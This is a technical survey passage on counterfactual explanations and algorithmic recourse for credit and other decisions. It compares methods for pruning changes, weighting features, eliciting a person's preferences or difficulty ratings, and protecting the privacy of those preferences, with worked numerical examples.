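You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, take the output of any counterfactual method and remove changes that it didn't need. Their algorithm, COLA, works on a group of people at once:

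1. Run any counterfactual method on the group.
2. Pair the people with the counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. Compute Shapley values for each person's features, with the paired counterfactual as the point of comparison.
4. Turn the sizes of these values into probabilities, draw a fixed number of person-feature cells, and copy the counterfactual's value into those cells only.

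Standard SHAP compares a person with the training data, which is the wrong comparison for pruning. Suppose an applicant owes far more than average, but the counterfactual leaves the debt unchanged and raises income. SHAP may give debt the highest score, even though copying the counterfactual's value for debt changes nothing.

You and colleagues tested COLA on HELOC, German Credit, hotel bookings and COMPAS (records for predicting reoffending), drawing from twelve classifiers and five counterfactual methods. To match the full effect of the original counterfactuals on the model's outputs, COLA needed 7.7 changes per person on HELOC, 3.1 on German Credit, 4.4 on hotel bookings and 2.5 on COMPAS, or 26% to 45% of the original changes. For 80% of the effect, it needed 13% to 24% of them. With standard SHAP scores in place of the paired ones, the procedure did not reach the full effect on any dataset.

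On German Credit, where the best possible pruning was feasible to compute, COLA came close to it for counterfactuals from DiCE but fell further short for those from a nearest-neighbour method. The limit on changes applies to the whole group, so one person may receive a long list of changes while another receives none. The pairing step uses an unweighted squared distance, so it still treats features equally.

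### Weights inside a clustering model

In some models the weights are part of the decision rule. Weighted *k*-means assigns each record to the nearest cluster centre, using a distance in which the squared difference on feature *v* is multiplied by a weight $\omega_v$. In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) ask what would move a record into another cluster. They compute the weights with SHARK, an algorithm that gives a feature more weight the less it varies within clusters, and use the same weights to measure the size of a change.

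Let $\Delta_v$ be the gap between the two cluster centres on feature *v*. Moving the record by $\delta_v$ brings it closer to switching clusters by an amount proportional to $\omega_v\Delta_v\delta_v$, and adds $\omega_v\delta_v^2$ to the weighted squared distance from the original record. At the minimum, every feature must give the same progress per unit of extra distance, so $\omega_v\Delta_v/(\omega_v\delta_v)$ is the same for all of them. Because each weight is used twice, it cancels, leaving $\delta_v$ proportional to $\Delta_v$. With two clusters and no limits, the smallest change is therefore parallel to the line between the centres, and the weights affect only its length. This fits the results on five numerical datasets, where the closest counterfactuals changed 99.4% to 100% of the features.

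For shorter explanations, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim use the weights in the opposite sense. They rank the features from the highest weight down, let only the top one vary, then the top two, and so on until the record can reach the target cluster. A high weight therefore makes changes to a feature count more in the distance, but also puts that feature first in line to be changed. This order is partly justified, because if only feature *v* may move, the weighted squared distance the record must move to switch clusters is proportional to $1/(\omega_v\Delta_v^2)$, which falls as the weight rises. But it falls faster as the gap between the centres widens, and the ranking ignores that gap. The method also may not find the smallest set of features that works, because it only adds features in ranked order. If the third feature would have been enough alone, the search still lets the first two vary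 as well.

These searches needed 1.8 of 4 features on average for the iris data, 3.3 of 13 for wine and 3.9 of 30 for breast cancer. The averages pool three set-ups, one of which used equal weights throughout, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

On five datasets with many yes-or-no columns, the weights became heavily concentrated. In German Credit, one of the 48 columns, which marks a category of credit history, took all the weight. In a heart failure dataset the column was smoking, and in a diabetes dataset it was having had a stroke. SHARK gives more weight to features that vary little within a cluster, and a yes-or-no column with the same value for every member doesn't vary at all. Changes to the other columns then count for nothing, apart from a tiny term that breaks ties. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim treat these datasets as stress tests and suggest grouping the columns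 for one categorical feature or limiting how concentrated the weights can become.

### High scores and reversed decisions

Methods that promote high-scoring features assume that those are the ones worth changing. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* by letting a counterfactual search change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. They sampled 200 people from each of three datasets. On German Credit, no top-three feature could reverse the decision alone in more than half of the attempts, and the rate was often below 30%. Searches that could change the 17 other features together succeeded almost every time, though they had the advantage of more features to change. Higher-ranked features did generally reverse more decisions than lower-ranked ones, so the scores carry some information.

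A score can also stay the same when the advice should change. In a case study with loan data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked at an applicant who could get credit either by asking for less or by showing more income. SHAP, applied to the decision, gave each feature a score of 0.5. When they lowered the highest acceptable risk of default by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to make both changes, but the scores were still 0.5 each. An algorithm like DisCERN queries the model after each value it copies, so misleading scores lead to longer advice but not to a refusal.

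Shapley values can fail more badly. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction, or equivalently, to no minimal set of changes that reverses it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist more widely, along with cases where a relevant feature scores zero. If the weights divided by the score, that relevant feature would have an infinite weight, and the search would never change it.

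Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* on methods whose scores add up to the prediction's difference from a baseline and combine linearly across models, as SHAP's do. For model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks that include recourse. This is a worst-case result, and the rankings that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested beat random guessing in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly once the task is clear.

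*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models no attribution method can both point towards a successful change and vary smoothly from person to person. For example, suppose a model approves anyone whose value on one feature is below 0 or above 10, and people can move by at most 6. Someone at 3 has to go down and someone at 7 has to go up. A score that varies smoothly between them must be zero somewhere, so it gives no direction to a person at that point, even though that person could succeed.

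One approach is to compute importance from counterfactuals by counting how often they change each feature. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tried this, and *CID* (2025) compares sets of counterfactuals on either side of the decision. *GradCFA* (2026) averages the model's gradients over the steps of the search. Using such scores as weights would be circular, because the counterfactuals already depend on the distance used to find them. The counts can also be misleading. On German Credit, DiCE most often changed two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that, unless the search keeps the number of changes small, counting cannot separate changes needed to alter the model's prediction from changes that had no effect on it.

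Another response is to drop scores. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses logical solvers to find a set of changes that guarantees a different prediction as long as certain other features stay fixed, whatever values the remaining features take. On tree ensembles and neural networks, these sets generally contained no more changes than those found by popular counterfactual methods. The paper's definition needs no distance, so it doesn't use weights, but it also doesn't measure how difficult the changes are.

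None of these scores reflects what a person can change. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, divide the credit for an existing counterfactual among its changes. In their example, a credit card applicant would be approved if they were 28 instead of 20 and had a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200, and age gets 46.7% of the credit. In one of DisCERN's examples, a loan applicant would have to reduce the money recovered after a default and increase the last repayment, but neither amount exists until the lender has paid out the loan. Wiratunga and colleagues let the algorithm change every feature, but acknowledge that this is rarely possible in practice.

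Hard constraints can remove such features, and the search usually still succeeds if many others remain. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues held single features fixed in tests on German Credit and census income data, and the search almost always succeeded, whichever of the top three features they fixed. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim froze features at random before running short searches. With three-quarters of the features frozen, 89% of searches on the breast cancer data, which have 30 features, still reached the target cluster, but only 24% did on the iris data, where a single feature was left.

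## Weights that the affected person states

The refused applicant knows whether she could find a better-paid job, and she can provide this information before the method starts its search. She can name the features she is unable to change, set limits on the rest, rank them by difficulty, or give each one a score.

The first two kinds of answer are hard constraints, which some methods have accepted for years. With *CERTIFAI* (2019), a user who earns $10,000 can limit the search to incomes of up to $15,000, which rules out suggestions like $900,000, and can fix a feature by allowing only its current value. In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025), users set how far each continuous feature may move from its current value. Participants in a user study in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) also set a permitted change for each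 feature before the search began.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, consider three questionnaires. In the first, a person sorts features into those she can and cannot change. In the second, she also ranks the changeable features by difficulty, and in the third, she scores each of them on a scale. The ranks and scores are soft constraints. Budde and colleagues prefer to ask these questions before suggesting any changes, because a method that relies on feedback on its first suggestions may start with ones she cannot carry out.

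It is less clear how much detail people want to give. Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank after a refusal. Sixty per cent wanted to influence the suggestions with scores, and 30% wanted several lists to choose from. But the survey had only one question, and participants did not have to give any scores. Budde and colleagues cite a study by Koh and colleagues in which limits on actions reduced participants' frustration, while setting priorities took more mental effort.

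Even a simple answer can be ambiguous. If the applicant says she can't change her savings, she may mean that she can't put more aside at the moment, though her savings might still grow if she earned more. A search that freezes savings rules out the profile with higher income and higher savings, although she could reach it. Budde and colleagues avoid this by modelling how features affect one another and applying the constraint only to what the person does directly.

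### A hard constraint as an infinite weight

Wang, Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, put hard and soft constraints on one menu. Their tool works with generalised additive models, which add up a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features. Next to each feature, the user picks a difficulty, and the tool multiplies that feature's distance by the matching number:

| Difficulty | Multiplier |
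|---|---|
| very easy | 0.1 |
| easy | 0.5 |
| neutral | 1 |
| hard | 2 |
| very hard | 10 |
| impossible | ∞ |

When a user rates changing a feature "impossible", GAM Coach deletes that feature's options from the integer programme that finds the recommendation, because multiplying an infinite weight by a change of zero is undefined. Users can also set acceptable ranges and cap the number of features that change. In an invented example, Eve has asked for a $15,000 loan, will accept no less than $12,000, and is about to move into a home she has bought. She sets the acceptable value for home ownership to "mortgage" and its difficulty to "very easy", and allows at most two changes. The tool then suggests a loan about $200 smaller, together with the mortgage she is already getting.

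A large finite weight doesn't rule out a change that the person can't make. Suppose the refused applicant can't earn more, and the bank gives income a weight of 1,000 instead of holding it fixed. She owes £4,000 and could save at most £1,000 more. Repaying the whole debt closes 0.4 of the 0.6 gap, and the extra savings close 0.15. Only income can close the remaining 0.05, so an L1 search recommends earning £1,000 more, however large the finite weight. With income fixed, the search correctly finds no solution.

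L2 recommends some change in income even when she could close the gap without it. With weights of 1 on debt and savings and no limits on either, the recommended raise is about £1,090 at an income weight of 10, £119 at a weight of 100 and £12 at a weight of 1,000. Increasing the weight further shrinks the raise but never brings it to zero.

A finite weight can be enough if features take only whole-number values within a fixed range. In *What If, But Privately*, Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025) search a database of accepted people for the one nearest to the applicant by squared distance. If *d* features each run from 0 to *R*, the changeable features can add at most $R^2d$ to the distance. If each fixed feature has a weight above $R^2d$, a one-step mismatch on any of them outweighs the largest possible change in all the changeable features. With five features that run from 0 to 10, a weight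 of 501 is enough. If the smallest distance is 501 or more, the applicant knows that nobody in the database matches her on all the fixed features. The weight doesn't remove bad matches, so someone still has to check the distance.

When Budde and colleagues used only soft weights, their methods still sometimes recommended changing the feature a person had ranked last. It is therefore safer to ask separately what a person can't change and what she would rather not change.

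### Scores as shares of the effort

Yetukuri and colleagues' method, UP-AR, uses three kinds of stated preference. For one of them, the user gives the continuous features scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Each score is the share of the total effort the user wants to spend on that feature. Someone who gives loan duration 0.8 and loan amount 0.2 would rather shorten the loan than borrow less. A higher score therefore means the user prefers more change in that feature, whereas a higher feature weight discourages change.

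The user can also set lower and upper bounds on any feature and rank the categorical ones, such as finding a guarantor or a co-applicant. Where the user states no preference, the method uses defaults from a domain expert.

The search starts from the person's actual data and moves in small steps:

1. For each feature, divide the user's score by the cost of the next step. The cost is the percentile-based one from Ustun and colleagues. Categorical features all have a score of 1.
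2. Turn these quotients into probabilities with a softmax, a function that gives larger numbers larger probabilities and makes them all sum to 1.
3. For each feature, draw at random with that probability whether it moves in this round.
4. Move the chosen features by one preset step, in the direction that the model's gradient shows will raise the chance of approval.
5. Repeat until the model approves or the steps run out.

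The bounds limit the available steps. The ranking decides which categorical feature the search considers first, and a simple override can enforce this order. In the paper's example, a user ranks co-applicant 3 and guarantor 2, so the search tries the guarantor first. The printed constraint reverses this order by allowing a guarantor only if the recommendation also includes a co-applicant. Reimplementations should follow the example, not the constraint.

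The softmax doesn't reproduce the user's shares exactly. Suppose a step in either loan feature costs 0.1, and no other feature may change. Scores of 0.8 for duration and 0.2 for amount then give quotients of 8 and 2. The softmax has a temperature setting, τ, and a lower τ favours the largest quotient more strongly. At τ = 1, the search moves duration with a probability of 99.8%, so the amount hardly changes. The probabilities are 80% and 20% only when τ is about 4.3. So whether people get the split they asked for depends on the step sizes and the temperature, which the developer sets.

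Yetukuri and colleagues measured the gap between the shares requested and the shares delivered. On three datasets with two models each, UP-AR had the smallest average gap in five of the six tests and tied for the smallest in the other. This is a weak comparison, because the five rival methods could not take the requests into account. When they drew the requested share for loan duration at random from five values between 0.4 and 0.8, the average gap was 0.19 for UP-AR and 0.34 for Ustun and colleagues' method. With UP-AR, a person who asks for 60% from one feature could easily get 40% or 80%.

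The same paper runs both methods on a logistic regression trained on German Credit data, for three applicants with the same loan request but different preferences. Alice and Bob want to put 80% of the effort into a shorter loan, but Bob rules out a guarantor. Chris wants to put 80% into a smaller loan.

| | Current request | Ustun and colleagues (all three) | Alice | Bob | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
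| Duration (months) | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 27 |
| Amount | $8,072 | $5,669 | $7,372 | $6,472 | $5,272 |
| Guarantor | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Because of his refusal, Bob has to shorten the loan by ten more months than Alice and reduce the amount by $900 more. Ustun and colleagues' method gives everyone the same advice because it uses the same cost function for everyone. Following that advice would cut the amount by $2,403, which would suit Chris better than Alice.

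### Cutting back unnecessary steps

When a search combines small steps with large categorical changes, it usually takes many small steps on duration and amount before it happens to pick a large change, such as adding a guarantor. Once the applicant has a guarantor, some of the earlier steps may be unnecessary.

UP-AR therefore has a second stage. It adds the categorical changes to every earlier point on the path, then steps backwards from the first approved point while the model still approves. In an invented example, an applicant wants to borrow $1,940 over 18 months. The first stage recommends a guarantor and a loan of $1,040 over 8 months. The second stage keeps the guarantor but raises the loan to $1,540 over 12 months.

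The correction shortened 38% of UP-AR's recommendations in tests on census income data and 26% in tests on the COMPAS reoffending data. In those cases, it removed unnecessary changes that made up 83% and 76% of the distance in the continuous features, respectively.

### Turning a rank or score into a weight

Most other searches need a weight for each feature, and people don't think in weights. Budde and colleagues convert ranks or scores with a formula. Write $s$ for the rank or score, with 1 the easiest, and $s_{\max}$ for the highest one the person gave to any changeable feature, or 2 if that is larger. The formula simplifies to

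$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\left(\frac{s-1}{s_{\max}-1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The shape parameter α decides how the weights rise between the two ends. For four ranked features and weights from 1 to 7:

| Profile | 1st (easiest) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concave (α = 0.5) | 1 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 7 |
| linear (α = 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| convex (α = 2) | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7 |

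The convex profile gives the two easiest features nearly the same penalty and puts most of the penalty on the hardest. The concave profile gives the easiest feature a much lower penalty than the other three, which have similar penalties. Features that the person can't change don't go through the formula, because a separate mask keeps the search from changing them.

The conversion loses information, as Budde and colleagues acknowledge. A ranking doesn't show how much harder one feature is to change than another. Suppose our applicant finds gaining a unit of income only 1.1 times as hard as repaying a unit of debt, and adding a unit of savings much harder than either. By her estimate, earning £12,000 more (1.2 units) takes 1.32 units of effort and repaying £6,000 takes 1.5, so she should earn more. But she ranks debt first, income second and savings third, which the linear profile converts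 to weights of 1, 4 and 7. The L1 search then scores the raise at 4.8 and the repayment at 1.5, and the bank advises her to repay the debt. Following that advice would take her about 14% more effort than earning more.

Scores can show how much harder one feature is to change than another, but the formula discards some of this information. It rescales each person's answers so that the hardest changeable feature gets the maximum weight. Someone who scores four features 1, 1, 1 and 2 gets weights of 1, 1, 1 and 7, and so does someone who scores them 1, 1, 1 and 4, even though the first person found the last feature only slightly harder to change than the others and the second found it close to impossible.

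Budde and colleagues also describe someone who can easily raise their income, but by no more than 10%, and could raise their savings by 50% with great difficulty. Neither a rank nor a score can record such limits, so a questionnaire has to ask for them too.

The person also does not choose α or the range of weights. Budde and colleagues tune both on validation data to work well across a broad population, so each person's weights still depend partly on other people's data.

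### Ranges, and features that move together

In *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024), users list the features they could change and set a range for each, but they don't give weights. The method then adds information about how the features are related in the data, which users can't easily supply.

UFCE uses mutual information to measure how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero if the two features are independent, and unlike a correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships. UFCE first narrows the user's ranges to values found among similar people with the desired outcome. It then runs three searches. One changes a single feature at a time, trying values from the middle of its range. Another changes pairs of features, starting with the pair that has the highest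 mutual information, and the last changes three features at once.

In the pair search, UFCE sets the first feature and predicts the second with a model trained on the data. If it raises the applicant's income by £5,000, it predicts the savings typical of someone with that income and her other features. This partly answers the objection from Barocas and colleagues that features don't change one at a time. But mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show whether higher income brings higher savings or the other way round. People who earn more may have saved for years, and the applicant's savings won't rise immediately when she gets a raise.

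Suffian and colleagues ran their tests on bank loan data with simulated users instead of real ones, letting each numerical feature rise by between 20% and 100% of its median absolute deviation. A result counted if the model gave the desired output, the profile was not an outlier, and enough of the changes came from the user's list. The three-feature search succeeded for 30 of 50 customers with the narrowest ranges and 48 with the widest. DiCE succeeded for 15 and 28 with the same ranges, and for only 4 and 8 without them. The comparison with DiCE without ranges is unfair, because its results were judged against limits it had not been given.

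UFCE picks the closest of the candidates that change the decision, using a distance that treats all features alike. A loan applicant can say that her income could rise by up to £5,000, but she cannot say that she would rather repay debt than raise her income.

### Hiding the weights from the lender

Budde and colleagues reasonably assume that people answer truthfully, since anyone who lies gets advice that doesn't suit them. But an applicant may have good reasons not to answer at all. Her limits and weights could reveal that she is ill or desperate for the money, and Barocas and colleagues warned that a lender could profit from such information.

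Meel and colleagues show that the affected person can, without revealing her weights, find the accepted person with the smallest weighted squared distance from her. The lender stores identical copies of the accepted people's profiles on three servers. Features and weights are whole numbers.

The affected person has data $x$ and weights $w$. She draws two lists of random numbers, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and sends server *n* the masked versions $x+\alpha_n Z_1$ and $w+\alpha_n Z_2$, where $\alpha_n$ is a public number that differs between servers. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so each server receives only uniform noise. The server computes the weighted distance to every stored profile from the masked numbers, adds randomness shared with the other servers, and returns the results.

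For each profile, each reply equals the true distance plus terms in $\alpha_n$, $\alpha_n^2$ and $\alpha_n^3$. She can calculate the $\alpha_n^3$ term and subtract it, which leaves three unknowns. The three replies give three equations, so she can solve for the distance. She then picks the profile with the smallest distance and fetches it with a second protocol that hides her choice from the servers. With *d* features and *M* profiles, the first stage takes $6d+3M$ numbers. For 20 features and 1,000 profiles, that is 3,120, which a phone can handle easily. Features that she can't change get the very large weight described earlier, and the servers can't see which features these are.

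The privacy guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only if the servers don't share the requests they receive. Anyone who saw the requests to two of them could subtract one from the other, recover the random numbers, and work out the affected person's data and weights. Since all the servers hold the lender's database, she has to trust the lender, or whoever runs the servers on its behalf, to keep the requests separate.

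The answer she receives is also the profile of another customer, the nearest one the bank accepted. That customer may be well past the approval threshold, so matching the profile could mean doing more than the bank requires. The scheme protects her privacy, but it gives her the record of someone who may never have agreed to share it.

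## Weights learned from the affected person's choices

With ranks and scores, a person has to describe her difficulties in general terms, and converting her answers into weights loses some of the information she gave. A lender could instead show her pairs of options and infer the weights from her choices. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, point out that most people could say whether their address or their income is easier to change, but few could say how many times easier.

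### From answers to strengths

They turn such answers into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives each feature *f* a strength $\beta_f$ and assumes that someone who compares two features will call *f* easier to change than *g* with probability

$$p_{f>g}=\frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f}+e^{\beta_g}}$$

The odds of choosing *f* over *g* are therefore $e^{\beta_f-\beta_g}$. If the refused applicant calls debt easier to change than income three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the strength of debt exceeds that of income by ln 3, or about 1.10. With more features, the software fits the strengths to all the answers together, so it can estimate the gap between two features that she never compared directly. Rawal and Lakkaraju then set the cost of changing a feature to $-\beta_f$.

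The model needs repeated answers because it estimates the gap between two features' strengths only from how often the person contradicts herself. The fitted gap therefore measures her consistency, which need not match how much harder one feature is to change than the other. Suppose our applicant finds income 1.1 times as hard to change as debt and always answers accordingly. The best-fitting gap is then infinite unless a prior assumption about plausible strengths keeps it finite. Another applicant, who finds income three times as hard to change as debt but gives the opposite answer one time in four, gets a gap of 1.10.

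Recourse research first used this approach with experts instead of applicants. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, wanted to show decision-makers the recourse available to a whole population in a short list of if-then rules. They proposed asking experts which of two features is harder to change, and set the probability for each pair to the share of experts who gave each answer. Because the question was about difficulty, they used the strengths directly as costs. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) fits the same model to made-up expert comparisons for the HELOC data. It gives the example that experts may know opening a new credit card is easier than paying off some debt without knowing how much easier. Both papers give every applicant the same costs.

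### The missing constant

Adding 5 to every strength leaves every probability in the model unchanged, so the person's answers can determine the strengths only up to an additive constant. The constant makes no difference when predicting choices, but it matters a great deal in a cost function.

Suppose an applicant must either earn £12,000 more (1.2 units) or repay £6,000 of debt (1.5 units) to be approved for a loan. The software sets the strength of income to 0 and that of debt to 1.10. Reversing the signs to get feature weights gives 0 for income and −1.10 for debt. A search using these weights would treat each pound of debt repaid as a gain and recommend repaying all of it, even if approval didn't require that. Somebody has to add a constant to make the weights positive, and the choice of constant can determine which change the search recommends.

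| Constant added | Weight on income | Weight on debt | Earn £12,000 more | Repay £6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.44 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 3.60 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.90 | 12.00 | 13.35 |

When the constant is below about 5.5, the L1 search recommends repaying debt. Above that, it recommends earning more, because the weights have become almost equal. The applicant's answers are the same in every row.

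Rawal and Lakkaraju do not discuss a shift in the 2024 paper. They draw their simulated strengths between 0 and 1, so the costs lie between −1 and 0. The issue does not arise because they measure only how well the fit recovers the strengths and do not pass the costs to a search. In the 2020 method, a feature's cost is the same however far the feature moves, and a separate term counts the distance. The constant therefore penalises each changed feature, so a larger constant favours recommendations that change fewer features.

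Choudhury and colleagues tried Bradley–Terry weights on real participants. They fit the model to each person separately, using a Gaussian prior, then negate the strengths and normalise them to add up to 1. If the prior is centred on zero, as is usual, the fitted strengths add up to exactly zero and can't be divided by their total, so an implementer has to shift or exponentiate them first.

Exponential weights, $e^{-\beta_f}$, are the better choice because adding a constant to every strength multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the closest working candidate unchanged. For our applicant, the weights on income and debt are in the ratio 3 to 1, so she should repay the debt. This still assumes that odds of 3 to 1 mean one change is three times as hard as the other, which the answers don't guarantee.

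### Choosing between whole plans

Some comparisons between single features make no sense, since nobody can say, for example, whether their race or their national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest comparing complete recommendations, and they prove that a ranking of the features is not enough to predict the answers. In their example, a lender refuses someone a $12,000 loan. The person could either borrow $10,000 and wait until age 31, or move to the suburbs and earn $1,000 more. If the values of $e^{\beta}$ for loan amount, address, income and age are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the model gives the first plan a 55% chance of being the easier one. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the order is the same but the chance drops to 32%.

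These percentages come from averaging $p_{f>g}$ over every pair made of one feature from each plan. Adding a task to a plan can therefore raise its calculated chance of seeming easier, even though an extra task can't make a plan easier. Suppose $e^\beta$ is 2 for savings, 1 for income and 10 for the number of bank accounts. The plan "earn more" has a one-in-three chance of seeming easier than "save more". If we add opening a bank account to "earn more", the chance rises to 58%, because opening an account is easy and raises the average.

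The method estimates the strengths by treating a preference for one plan over another as a preference for each feature in the first over each feature in the second, with less weight per pair when the plans are long. In simulations with 20 features and plans of up to six changes, Rawal and Lakkaraju found that this was enough to learn the individual strengths, though they have no proof that it always is. The simulated people answered according to the averaging formula itself.

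This reading also discards the amounts, which is a bigger loss. In the previous section, an applicant who found income 1.1 times as hard as debt got the wrong advice from her own ranking. Had the bank asked her to choose between earning £12,000 more and repaying £6,000, she would have picked the raise. That answer shows that a unit of income is less than 1.25 times as hard for her as a unit of debt, which is enough for the search, so she never needs to supply the 1.1. The Bradley–Terry reading would record only that income is easier for her than debt, which is false per unit and could lead the search to wrong advice when the next decision requires different amounts.

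### A cost for each step, and a belief about the weights

PEAR keeps the amounts. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, treat a recommendation as a sequence of actions, each of which changes one feature. The cost of changing feature *k* from $x_k$ to $x'_k$ is

$$C_k=w_k\,|x_k-x'_k|+\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{parents}(k)}v_{jk}\,x_j$$

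The first part is the weighted L1 distance. The second part, which has its own weights $v_{jk}$, adds an amount that depends on the current values of other features, the "parents" of *k* in a diagram that the developer draws beforehand. For instance, a manager may get a raise more easily than a junior employee does, so the weight from job level to income would be negative. The cost of a whole plan *I*, written $C(I\mid w)$, is the sum of the costs of its steps.

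The order of the steps can change the total. Suppose two features both start at 1, the first is a parent of the second, and $w_1=1$, $w_2=0.5$ and $v_{12}=1$. Raising both to 2 gives a total of 3.5 if the first feature moves first, because the link between them then adds 2 to the second step. In the other order the link adds only 1, and the total is 2.5. The amount added doesn't depend on how far the feature moves, so a manager's advantage in the formula is as large for a £100 raise as for a £10,000 one.

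Changing a parent feature alters only how hard later steps are. For example, a new degree may make a raise easier to get, but the software doesn't assume that the degree itself raises anyone's salary. De Toni and colleagues argue that people can judge such changes in difficulty themselves, while a causal model of salaries is hard to obtain.

PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights and refines it with each answer:

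1. Take the average weights under the current distribution and generate candidate plans that would reverse the decision, using reinforcement learning and a tree search.
2. Pick two to four of them as a choice set and ask the person which she prefers.
3. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule. The update assumes that she picks plan *I* with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda C(I\mid w)}$, so she usually prefers the cheaper plan but sometimes errs when the costs are close.
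4. Apply the first step of her chosen plan to her simulated profile and ask the next question from there.

After the last question, the software returns the best plan it can find under the average of the updated weights.

The choice set has to be informative. PEAR scores it by the expected utility of selection, which is the negative of the average cost of the plan the person would pick from the set. The average covers the different weights the person might have. For example, a bank might think it equally likely that an applicant finds a unit of income three times as hard to change as a unit of debt, or the reverse.

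| Offered | If income is harder | If debt is harder | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| earn £12,000 more | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| repay £6,000 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| both, and she picks | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.35 |

Offering two versions of the raise would leave the average near 2.4. Contrasting plans therefore score better, and the bank also learns which kind of person she is from her choice between them. Finding the best possible set is too slow for a conversation, so PEAR builds the set one plan at a time, adding whichever plan improves the score most.

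De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on census incomes and on credit records from a Kaggle competition, using simulated users with randomly drawn weights. They measured regret, the extra cost of the final plan compared with the plan PEAR would find given the true weights. They scaled regret so that a plan based on population-average weights, before any questions, scores 1. The table shows the best and worst results after ten questions.

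| Data | Four options, no errors in answers | Two options, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Credit records | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Each question thus removed 5 to 9 per cent of the avoidable cost on average. Noise in the answers and the number of plans to choose from together make a large difference, and four plans are harder to compare than two.

De Toni and colleagues overstate PEAR's advantage when they say its plans cost at least 50% less than those of methods that ignore preferences. A regret of 0.45 means that the plans remove 55% of the avoidable cost, which is less than 55% of the total cost. In their direct comparison on the census data, with noisy answers, PEAR's plans cost 147 on average, about half as much as those of FARE, the method on which PEAR builds. But they cost only 5% less than those of CSCF, an evolutionary method that used the average weights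 and asked users no questions. However, CSCF found a plan for only 78% of users, while PEAR found one for nearly all of them.

Removing every link between features from PEAR's diagram, which leaves a plain weighted L1 distance, raised the cost by about 18% on the census data and 6% on the credit data. The researchers drew the diagrams by hand, and the simulated users followed them exactly, so real people might gain less from the links.

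### Costs in which features interact

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, object that a suitable diagram is rarely available. Their method, ReAP, learns the interactions from the answers. It assumes a Mahalanobis cost,

$$c_A(x,x_0)=(x-x_0)^{\top}A\,(x-x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the factual instance and *A* is a symmetric matrix. The diagonal entries of *A* are ordinary feature weights on squared changes. The other entries make a pair of changes cheaper or dearer in combination. With weights of 1 on income and savings and an interaction of −0.5, raising either by one unit costs 1, and raising both costs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the extra savings come free with the extra income. Raising income while running savings down costs 3. Unlike PEAR's formula, the matrix can't represent order, because it scores only the start and the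 end.

ReAP starts from all the matrices the applicant might have and rules some out with each answer. It shows her the profiles of two people whom the model accepted, and she chooses which she would rather become. If she chooses the first, ReAP keeps only the matrices that give the first a lower cost, or at least not a much higher one. This condition is linear in *A*, so each question divides the set of possible matrices along a hyperplane. To choose a question, the software computes the Chebyshev centre of the remaining set, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it, and looks for the pair whose hyperplane passes closest to that point, so that either answer removes a large part of the set. Checking every pair of accepted people would take too long, so ReAP sorts them by estimated cost and compares only neighbours in that order.

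Multiplying every entry of *A* by ten changes none of the answers, just as adding a constant to every score changes none in the Bradley–Terry model. The ambiguity is harmless here because rescaling the cost function doesn't change which profile minimizes it. Nguyen and colleagues fix the largest eigenvalue of *A* at 1.

Contradictory answers are harder to handle. If the applicant prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no matrix that fits all three answers. Nguyen and colleagues let the software ignore a fixed share of the answers, but standard solvers don't support the resulting type of optimisation problem.

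When the questions end, many matrices usually remain possible. One version of ReAP therefore minimises the cost under the worst of them, plus a penalty for missing approval. Another builds a path in which each step leads to a real person's profile.

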